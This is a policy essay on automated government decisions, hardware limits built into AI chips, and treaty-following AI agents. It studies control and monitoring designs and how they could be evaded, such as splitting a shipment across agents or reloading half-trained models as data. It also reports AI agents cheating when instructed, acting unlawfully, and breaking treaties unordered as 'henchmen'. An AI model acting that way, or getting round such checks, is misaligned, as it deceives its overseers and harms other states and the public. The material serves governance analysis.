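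### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands used more sophisticated software. From 2013 its tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that a foreign nationality raised the score and that reviewers received no explanation for a high score. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million that year, partly for this use of nationality.

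The score only selected a family for review. The worst financial harm came from how officials then applied the law. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €1,700 of the remaining €2,000. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, they could have to repay the entire €10,000 because they could not account for €300. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

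The model did not find all the victims, either. In some cases, investigators suspected a whole childcare agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of the parents who used it. Calling the scandal something an algorithm did is therefore misleading, though the model did direct suspicion towards foreigners and made that suspicion look like a technical result.

Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many lost savings or homes. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, and his party won the scheduled election two months later.

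### When a score counts as a decision

European courts have become less willing to accept a government's claim that an official made the decision when the official acted on a model's score. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. An official still had to decide whether to investigate anyone it flagged.

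The court held that being flagged by SyRI already had a significant effect on a person's private life. Neither the people affected nor the judges could check the risk model, because the government had refused to disclose it, arguing that people would learn how to avoid detection. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

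In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, and a bank that had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. EU data protection law generally bars decisions that seriously affect a person if they rest solely on automated processing. Exceptions require safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. Under that reading, neither company would have been fully answerable, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

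In the EU, the housing benefit claimant in the earlier example could now argue that the city's caseworker relied so strongly on the risk score that the score itself counted as the decision. She would still need to show how much weight the caseworker gave it, and the court did not define "strongly".

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had used an automated credit check to refuse an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

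### What Albania's AI minister has decided

Albania appears to have gone much further than the Netherlands or Australia, but only on paper. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI avatar, as a minister. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption". According to Fortune (2025), the avatar told parliament a week later that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them".

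As far as is publicly known, Diella has not decided any tenders. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), the IT expert Besmir Semanaj finds no public evidence that Diella has become an autonomous decision-maker. According to Tirfax News, Rama had promised that a procurement system run 95 per cent by AI would be fully operational by the end of 2026.

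In November 2026 he announced that the government was ready to start building it. According to the Media and Information Agency's government statement, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella would assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would not have to collect certificates. It would also help to draft specifications, calculate spending limits and evaluate bids, but officials would continue to make the decisions. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that a second assistant, "Gjoni", is to join it.

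The law also keeps a person in charge. The president's decree gives Rama direct responsibility for Diella, as Tirana Times reported. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade, but Diella is different*, Kayser-Bril notes that rigging a tender is risky when several people have to cooperate, but worries that if the software did choose bids and nobody could audit it, an insider could favour one company by changing the code or the training data and leave no trace.

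A government that replaces a suspect official with software still has to trust the people who run the software, and prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella. They accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. None of the accused had been indicted by August, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

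### What people say they would accept

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested attitudes to using AI to decide the EU's budget in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020). The 572 participants in their online experiment read that politicians, an AI system or both together would make the decision, then rated the arrangement on input, throughput and output legitimacy.

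Participants rated politicians acting alone highest on input. Their ratings of the quality of the process and the expected results did not differ significantly between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. Participants tended to regard AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

The finding about the mixed arrangement needs some caution. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 190 people, which gave the experiment about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller loss of legitimacy from adding AI. Participants also judged only a description and did not experience a budget that gave their region less money than they expected.

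A 2021 survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries by Spain's IE University seems to contradict the experiment. In it, 51 per cent of the Europeans favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, though 69 per cent of British respondents were against. Some of the support may have reflected dislike of politicians more than confidence in AI, since the proposal would have reduced their number.

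In *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested how different descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and policing changed people's views. Descriptions that emphasized efficiency gains raised trust in the institution but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that people might be unable to understand the system's decisions, challenge them or reverse the move to AI. A government could therefore win support for an automated system early on and lose that support after the first scandal, when the system had become hard to remove.

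In a 2023 experiment, the Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen presented people with two cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, but the effects differed between the cases. This fits the Austrian ruling, since few people can make use of a formula.

### Reasons that people can contest

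Public acceptance does not settle whether a decision is legitimate, because people can accept a bad system or reject a good one. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that people should be able to contest the reasons for automated decisions. An agency normally has to consult the public when it changes a rule, and a person can normally ask for a hearing when the agency applies a rule to them. But programmers can change a rule while translating it into code, without a consultation or a hearing. Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules.

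American courts weigh the cost of a hearing against its likely benefit to the person involved. Citron argues that this undervalues hearings about automated decisions, because correcting a faulty line of code exposed in one person's hearing helps everyone the code affects. One properly argued case about income averaging could have had that effect in Australia in 2016, if officials had applied the ruling to everyone else affected.

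The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that automated systems can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions, which must leave room for people to take part in them and understand them. He draws on an older argument against rule by experts, which holds that even if some people know best, the rest may reasonably refuse to accept their authority. By the same reasoning, people may refuse to accept the authority of a system too complex for humans to understand, even if it gets every case right. Danaher doubts that governments will find an easy way to keep the benefits of such systems while preserving real participation.

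The usual reply is that human officials are opaque too. A caseworker can reject a claim and give a plausible reason that is not the real one. John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people, since nobody expects an account of what happened in a caseworker's brain. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a related point about bias. An auditor can run an application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's nationality, and compare the results. The same test would not work on a caseworker, who would remember the first application.

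Distrust of officials can make automated decisions more attractive. In a 2021 survey experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when the police force had few Black officers.

Robodebt provides evidence for both sides. The formula was clear, and it was people who hid the legal advice, which supports the reply to Danaher. But a harsh caseworker harms only the people whose files reach that desk, whereas one mistaken formula produced false debts all over the country. That uniformity also made the mistake easier to correct once the government conceded it, because it could cancel the debts together. Finding and reversing the decisions of a thousand prejudiced caseworkers would have been much harder.

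The comparison with humans is weakest where a government uses an automated system to avoid giving reasons. A caseworker's stated reason may be false, but a claimant can check it against the file or question the caseworker at a hearing. The Dutch reviewers could not have answered questions about the risk score, because they didn't know the reasons for it either.

### How states differ from citizens

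Danaher's objection is weaker for states. A government can help to write a treaty, study the proposed system, refuse to join, or leave later, whereas the student had no say in whether Australia averaged her income. A state that agreed to a particular formula, and could have stayed out, has less reason to complain that it wasn't consulted. The objection is stronger if the formula changes after ratification, or if staying out means losing access to essential technology.

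The need for reasons applies almost as fully to treaties. A government accused of breaking a treaty has to explain itself to its parliament, and other governments have to decide whether to impose penalties. An unexplained score isn't enough for either task. Large states could check a finding with their own satellites and scientists, but a small state might have to take it on trust. The Federal Court described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between Australia's government and welfare recipients. A similar asymmetry could exist between a small country and a treaty body that relied on data and models from a great power.

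Asking a state to prove its innocence is fairer than asking a former student, because the operator of a nuclear plant or data centre knows in advance that it must keep records and has staff to do it. Even so, some accusations would be hard for a state to answer. If a monitoring system flagged a military data centre for forbidden AI training, the government might have accurate records showing that it was using the computers to design aircraft, but refuse to give those records to a rival.

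States are also less able than individuals to get a mistake corrected. An Australian court could approve orders that bound the government, and 433,000 people benefited. An international court can usually hear a dispute between governments only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can refuse to obey a false finding more easily than an individual can, but it may never get a ruling that the finding was false, and other states could then keep punishing it.

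The people inside the state cannot refuse in the same way. When sanctions returned in 2025, an Iranian importer could lose customers and access to foreign banks because of a mechanism his government had accepted ten years earlier. Like the student whose pay was averaged, he had no say in the result.

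## Limits built into AI chips

Russia and China could ignore the sanctions that returned in 2025 because their own officials would have had to apply them. Some researchers want to build part of an AI agreement into the chips, so that applying that part would not depend on officials. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to defeat the controls in the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed proposal, called flexHEG, to seal an AI chip in a case with a second processor that controls all the data going in and out. If someone forces the case open, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers would publish the whole design so that rival governments could examine it. They want the device to act as a trusted third party because they doubt that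 the major powers would trust any existing body with their AI secrets.

### Reporting and blocking

The simplest designs only report information, such as a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method usually shows little more than which country a chip is in.

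Chips could also report what they have been computing. When several chips train a model together, each would pass on a signed record of the operations behind its results. The record has to list each chip's operations separately so that none are counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, even though the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. With accurate records, a company could prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the exact total or anything else about the model.

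An owner can stop reporting at any time, and other states would then have to decide how to respond. Designs that block computation don't depend on that response. One such design requires the owner to renew a licence every few months to keep the chip running. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner could block a stop signal but could not forge a renewal. The licence can arrive by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. But if licences last three months, a company that loses its permission may be able to keep using the chip for almost three months.

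The issuer of a licence can single out one owner. The full flexHEG proposal can instead apply the same rules to every chip, for example by blocking large training runs that skip a safety test. States can also share control, so that some computations need approval from more than one government. Finke describes a version in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. He treats this as the favourable case and plans for a case without shared keys, where states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation.

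| Design | Who controls it | What it takes to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Location reports | Whoever runs the timing servers | Not replying |
| Workload reports | The chip's owner, who chooses what to prove | Not reporting |
| Renewable licence | The authority that signs licences | Defeating or replacing the chip |
| Agreed rules | The states that sign rule changes | Defeating or replacing the chip |
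| Shared keys | The states that hold the keys | Defeating or replacing the chip |

### One training run

Suppose a company in Seoul wants to train a model with three times the computation that the chips' rules allow. The rules permit exceptions if the United States, China and the EU all sign. Under a flexHEG design, the request might go like this:

1. The company sends each of the three authorities a plan giving the size of the run, its purpose and the safety tests.
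2. Each authority that approves signs the plan with its secret key.
3. The company loads the signatures into its chips, which check them against public keys installed at the factory.
4. The run starts. The chips keep a joint count of operations and block any that would exceed the approved total.

If China refuses, the company can still start the run, but the chips stop it at the ordinary limit, a third of the way through. The company might then try to load the half-trained model back in as ordinary data and begin a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips delay loading large amounts of unexplained data, perhaps by three months. They calculate that a developer would then need at least 30 months to reach ten times the limit. The company in Seoul needs only three times the limit, so this would delay it by about six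 months. Requiring an auditor to explain the data would be stricter, but it would bring people back into the process.

People also have to judge the plan's purpose, because the chips cannot. A computation that searches software for security flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a basic arrangement in which only a small group of major states or blocs can change the rules, and every one of them must sign. Neither the company nor South Korea's parliament can change them. Smaller states might share one signature. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chips lock if the owner has not installed a new set by then. If the signers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

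An update can also change who approves later updates, or how many signatures those updates need. South Korea could therefore accept one group of approvers when it joined and be subject to a different group a few years later. Petrie and colleagues would like the rules to restrict future rules, which might prevent this, but they doubt that early versions of the technology could enforce such restrictions.

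### Three key-holders

The number of approvals required matters as much as who gives them. Suppose three key-holders judge each request independently, and each refuses a safe run 10 per cent of the time, through error or excessive caution, and approves a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time.

| Approvals required | Safe run blocked | Dangerous run approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Two | 2.8% | 10.4% |
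| Three | 27.1% | 0.8% |

If two approvals are required, a safe run is blocked when at least two key-holders refuse it. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. Requiring two approvals looks like the best compromise on these invented figures, unless a dangerous run would be so harmful that a 10 per cent chance of approving one is unacceptable.

Governments do not judge independently, though. If one approval is enough, each key-holder can approve its own projects and the others cannot stop it. If two approvals are needed and two key-holders are allies who always vote together, the third has no influence. The chance of blocking a safe run then rises to 10 per cent and the chance of approving a dangerous one to 20 per cent, as if a single government decided. The allies could also refuse the third country's requests until it made concessions on something else. If all three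 must approve, any one of them can block the other two's requests in the same way.

The designers partly avoid this choice by setting different requirements for different decisions. The ordinary licence that keeps a chip running could need a signature from only one of several major states, so all of them would have to refuse before a country's computers shut down. New rules would need signatures from all of these states, because a majority might otherwise write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one rival.

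The chips could also permanently allow a minimum set of uses, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run, and so could models that the authorities had approved as safe, whatever happened to the licence. A hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans during a dispute between governments. But nobody could force owners to install a correction if the minimum had a loophole or an approved model proved dangerous.

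### What exists in late 2026

Some of the technology needed to build limits into AI chips already exists. Certain chips encrypt the data they process and produce signed statements about the software they are running. Researchers have used these features in a prototype that tests a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. In 2025, the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were working on credible records of how a model was trained. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that location checks based on reply times have been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips.

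The complete flexHEG was still a design in April 2025, when its proponents hoped to have it ready for large-scale use by 2027. Their own estimates suggest that this was optimistic for devices built into new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the device to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the process would finish between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips might take only two to four years, if the parts fit easily into current data centres.

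American lawmakers have focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 8 December the House's annual defence bill included it, and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

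The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism need not be a device. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists on-site audits and certificates from American companies as alternatives to timing a chip's replies. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", so an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could hide things. None of the listed methods would limit what a chip computes.

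The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

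Petrie and colleagues expect export controls of this kind to help produce the technology for an international agreement, since early use would expose faults and build confidence. The controls could also hinder an agreement, because a Chinese official who first encounters location tracking as an American measure against China may be slow to accept a related device as neutral. The designers acknowledge that governments could rely on such early systems only as a stopgap, because no international body would have watched the chips being made.

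### Can rivals trust the same chip?

A country that designs a security chip could hide a way around it. Publishing the design helps, but experts might miss a subtle flaw, and the factory might not follow the design. *International Security Applications* therefore proposes that rival states develop the most sensitive parts together, justify each choice to one another, and keep representatives in the factories. Inspectors would also examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. They would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. The sampling is therefore much better at catching a plan to free a whole data centre from the chips' limits than a plan to steal a single powerful model, which might require only one compromised device.

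If rivals cannot agree on a common security processor, each device could contain two, one from each bloc, and lock whenever their outputs differ. The designers suggest this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. But either bloc's processor could lock the device by producing a different output, which brings back the problem of requiring every key-holder's approval.

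Limits built into AI chips could be open to sabotage by a hostile government or a hacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that checking location by timing a chip's replies protects privacy and would let American companies export more. That addresses concerns about surveillance better than concerns about hacking. The flexHEG designers address sabotage more directly by proposing to keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor that receives updates, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They would also put enforcement only in specialised AI chips, not in phones.

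Chips already sold have no such device. The designers propose a census based on manufacturers' records, inspections of large clusters, and refitting some older hardware. They would probably exempt gaming cards. They concede that a government could hide some chips, but argue that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead, so controlling the frontier as it moves is enough. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop any country from racing too far ahead, but it would not satisfy the MIRI researchers, who want to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability even as training methods improve.

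The countries that make chips would also be less tightly bound than the countries that buy them. A state with its own factories could leave the agreement by producing chips without the device, while an importer would have to find someone willing to sell it such chips. The designers reply that new production takes time, giving other states a chance to react, and that no state has a complete supply chain for frontier chips today. States could keep it that way by spreading production among themselves, but that would mean asking any country close to self-sufficiency to give up a large advantage.

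### If only one side breaks the lock

The designers themselves are wary of enforced rules. If one state secretly learned to disable the device on its own chips, the rules would still restrict its rivals' chips. That state could then refuse to sign any update that would lift the restrictions.

*International Security Applications* uses a simple model in which two powers each value keeping the agreement at 1, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state that cheats first and then has a probability *p* of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *p*, or 1.35*p*. Cheating is better than keeping the agreement only if *p* is above 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a state values winning, which nobody can measure.

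When chips only report, the other side can respond at once, so the side that cheats may still have only about a 50 per cent chance of winning. When chips enforce the rules, the other side may need months to unlock its machines. If that raised the cheating side's chance to 80 per cent, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would no longer hold.

The designers therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the dangers that led states to sign it. Such an agreement would lack much of the hardware's appeal, since a government could again leave simply by changing its mind. If the agreement collapsed, every country would also have plenty of unrestricted computing power right away, which could start a very fast race. Rules enforced by the chips would be better if a few hours of forbidden computing could do irreversible harm or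 give one side a decisive lead. In April 2025 the designers did not find that particularly plausible.

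## AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A limit built into a chip can count operations but cannot determine their purpose. In *Treaty-Following AI*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in December 2025, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose building the limit into the AI agents that may soon do much of a government's work. These agents would carry out their state's instructions except where this would violate a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents of 2025 were too unreliable for this and intended the proposal for more capable ones.

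The idea of AI agents that refuse to break a treaty grew out of law-following AI, a proposal about domestic law. The ALI Adviser's *Law-Following AI* summarises the original argument that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for, but "only within the bounds of the law". O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, explain that this matters most for governments because immunity, pardons and the state's greater resources make officials hard to punish afterwards. Legal systems therefore try to stop unlawful government acts in advance, and a law-following agent would do the same by refusing an unlawful order.

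A treaty-following agent checks its plans only against the treaty, instead of against all of the law. It has no legal duties of its own, because only states are parties to the treaty.

### The agent, the text and the proof

The agent consists of a model and the tools that let it act, such as an email account or a freight-booking service. The treaty can be far longer than usual, because the agent can search thousands of pages before acting. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine treaties with rules for a single military base or undersea cable, and with answers to loopholes the drafters foresee. They admit that longer texts are harder to negotiate and may contradict themselves.

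The text could even be a non-binding agreement. The state would then have no legal obligation to follow it, but its agents would obey it as strictly as they would a binding treaty.

The agent checks whether a plan is lawful before acting on it, and refuses if it is not, whatever the penalty for breaking the treaty. An agent that considered only the penalties would violate the treaty whenever the benefits outweighed them.

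Other governments also need proof that the agent in use is the agreed one. To check an ordinary treaty on military AI, inspectors might have to read each government's orders to its agents, which would reveal its plans. If the agents reliably refuse forbidden orders, inspectors can check the agents without reading the orders. The proposal might therefore ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

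Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several ways to check that AI agents follow a treaty. Inspectors could compare the model running in a data centre with the approved version. They could also monitor electricity use for signs of computation that the agent's written reasoning does not account for. Agents could also connect to a certified server, where an independent AI agent would audit a random sample of their legal judgements.

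Suppose the server examines 1 per cent of decisions and detects every violation among them. It would catch at least one of 40 forbidden decisions about 33 per cent of the time, close to the level at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in Gan's game. If there were only one forbidden decision, the server would catch it 1 per cent of the time. The server would also receive some of the government's real orders, so a little of the secrecy problem would return.

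### Loyal but lawless

Maas and Olasunkanmi call an AI agent loyal but lawless, or a "henchman", if it serves its government faithfully and ignores the law. Officials could order such an agent to cheat on a treaty. Less obviously, it could cheat without an order because it judges that cheating would help the government.

Suppose two states have agreed not to hack each other's power grids. One of them tells an AI agent to gather intelligence, and the agent breaks into the other's grid because the information there is useful. The government can truthfully deny ordering the attack, but the victim cannot tell whether the denial is true, because a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

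A state that intends to keep a treaty may be unable to convince others of this while it uses AI agents that would follow orders to break it. Honest governments therefore have a selfish reason to want agents that refuse such orders, since this would make their denials of cheating believable.

### A shipment of chips

Suppose Country A has joined a treaty that forbids its parties to transfer advanced AI chips "directly or indirectly" to states outside it. An official in A's trade ministry tells a logistics agent to send 2,000 chips to a distributor in Country B, which is a party, and to book onward freight to Country C, which is not. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a loop of reasoning that the agent could work through before acting:

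1. It notices a possible treaty problem, because the chips will end up in Country C.
2. It finds the relevant provision and lists plausible readings. "Indirectly" might cover any sale where the seller knows the chips will travel on, or only sales through the seller's own subsidiaries.
3. If the text does not settle the matter, it looks at other rules of international law and at rulings by any tribunal the treaty has set up, then ranks the readings.
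4. It estimates the chance that the shipment would be a breach, say 90 per cent, and compares this with the legal risk the treaty allows, say 5 per cent.
5. It refuses, and suggests delivering the chips to a buyer in Country B who will use them there.

The permitted risk has to be above zero, or the agent would refuse almost everything. But if 200 shipments each carried exactly a 5 per cent risk, about ten would breach the treaty. Full legal research on every shipment would also cost too much, so the agent might rely on rules of thumb and stored answers to common questions, and save full research for doubtful cases.

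The official could still claim that the buyer in Country C is a branch of Country A's own embassy, and the agent might have no way to check. She could also split the work, with one agent selling the chips, another booking the freight and a third filling in the customs forms, so that each sees only a lawful part of the plan. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that even if the agents did see the whole plan, each might conclude that another agent was responsible for the illegal part.

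### Cheating by dial

The claim that AI agents comply with dishonest requests more readily than people do rests on 13 experiments reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, whatever the die had shown. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program by writing explicit rules, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional, and the results were almost the same.

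| How participants handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Participants who used the dial never had to state the lie explicitly, which may be why so many of them cheated. An official could similarly avoid ordering a treaty violation by telling an agent to get the chips delivered cheaply and letting it choose the route.

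Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write ordinary instructions for human and AI agents, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. A later version replaced the dice with earnings on which participants owed a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross. The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

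In the dice task, people did not ask AI agents to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to, and in the tax task the difference was small. The gap in cheating came mainly from what the agents agreed to do. But the stakes were tiny and the models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in an export ministry in 2026.

The experiments with warnings may be more useful to treaty drafters. The most effective warning forbade the exact form of cheating and came at the end of the user's message. In the dice task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time under every other warning, including a general reminder about honesty. But the user of a government agent may be the official who wants to cheat, and she would leave the warning out. The treaty therefore has to constrain the agent somewhere its users cannot edit.

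### How well models know and obey the law

An agent also needs to be good at law. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading student contest in international law. Judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, with some near-perfect scores, but found the substantive analysis weak. In a simulated war-crimes appeal, OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent closely and paid little attention to whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Law students had behaved similarly, but professional judges had not.

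The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more troubling weakness when they asked models about customary international law, which depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but further questioning showed that they had relied on a general search that included sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

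Tests of whether AI models obey the law give very different results depending on how obvious the violation is. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 600 innocent-looking work requests that an agent could fulfil lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The models acted lawfully in only 38 to 55 per cent of runs.

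The order to ship chips is more like the work requests, because it would not mention "smuggling". Lichkovski and colleagues also gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant laws and found that this made a negligible difference. That is discouraging for a proposal in which the agent consults a treaty, though they tried this on only one model, from 2025, and the test excluded many runs in which models never used the necessary tool.

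*WARBENCH* (2026) found gaps in compliance with the law of armed conflict in every model it tested on 136 military scenarios, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A model's refusal rate did not reliably predict how lawfully it acted when it did not refuse. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were no less violent than the others. An agent that refused less often in some regions would give some treaty partners less protection than others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) studies the series of choices that models make in simulated conflicts, not just their refusals, because many decisions in war are not clearly lawful or unlawful.

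### Who answers for the agent

If the agent ships the chips anyway, Country A may not have broken the treaty. Under the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission set out in 2001, the answer depends on attribution, or whether the act counts as the state's own. It generally doesn't matter whether the government meant any harm. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as customary law.

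| Article | Acts that count as the state's | The logistics agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Those of a state organ | Covered if national law makes it one, or perhaps if it depends completely on the state |
| 5 | Those of a body with governmental powers | Covered if it may, for example, issue export licences |
| 7 | Those of an organ or such a body that exceeds its authority | Covered even if it ignored its orders, provided Article 4 or 5 applies |
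| 8 | Those done on the state's instructions or under its control | Covered if the official ordered the shipment |
| 11 | Those the state adopts as its own | Covered if the government later endorses the shipment |

The commission's commentary on the articles is an obstacle. Under the commentary, a state cannot act by itself, so an act can count as the state's only if a person or group did something or failed to do it. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a human deploys, configures and instructs the agent, which may be enough. Other scholars think existing law does not support this. If they are right, Country A might be responsible only for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other states, and sending chips to Country C might not count as such harm.

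Article 8 is also hard to apply when an agent acts against its orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that a state still controls such an agent, and more directly than it controls a militia it pays, because it can cut off the agent's computing power during an operation. This argument is persuasive if an official is monitoring the agent, but an agent can book freight for a chip shipment in seconds, and the official may not find out until the chips have left.

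One proposal is to treat AI agents as entities without legal personality whose acts are attributed to the state that deploys them, and to write this into the treaty. Its proponents reject giving agents legal personality under international law because that would separate the agent from the state, which is the party the treaty is meant to bind.

Such a clause would also close a loophole. A private company has no direct duties under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only under the national laws that carry it out. A sophisticated agent could reason that the treaty does not apply to it because it is neither a party to the treaty nor a state official.

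### What "indirectly" means

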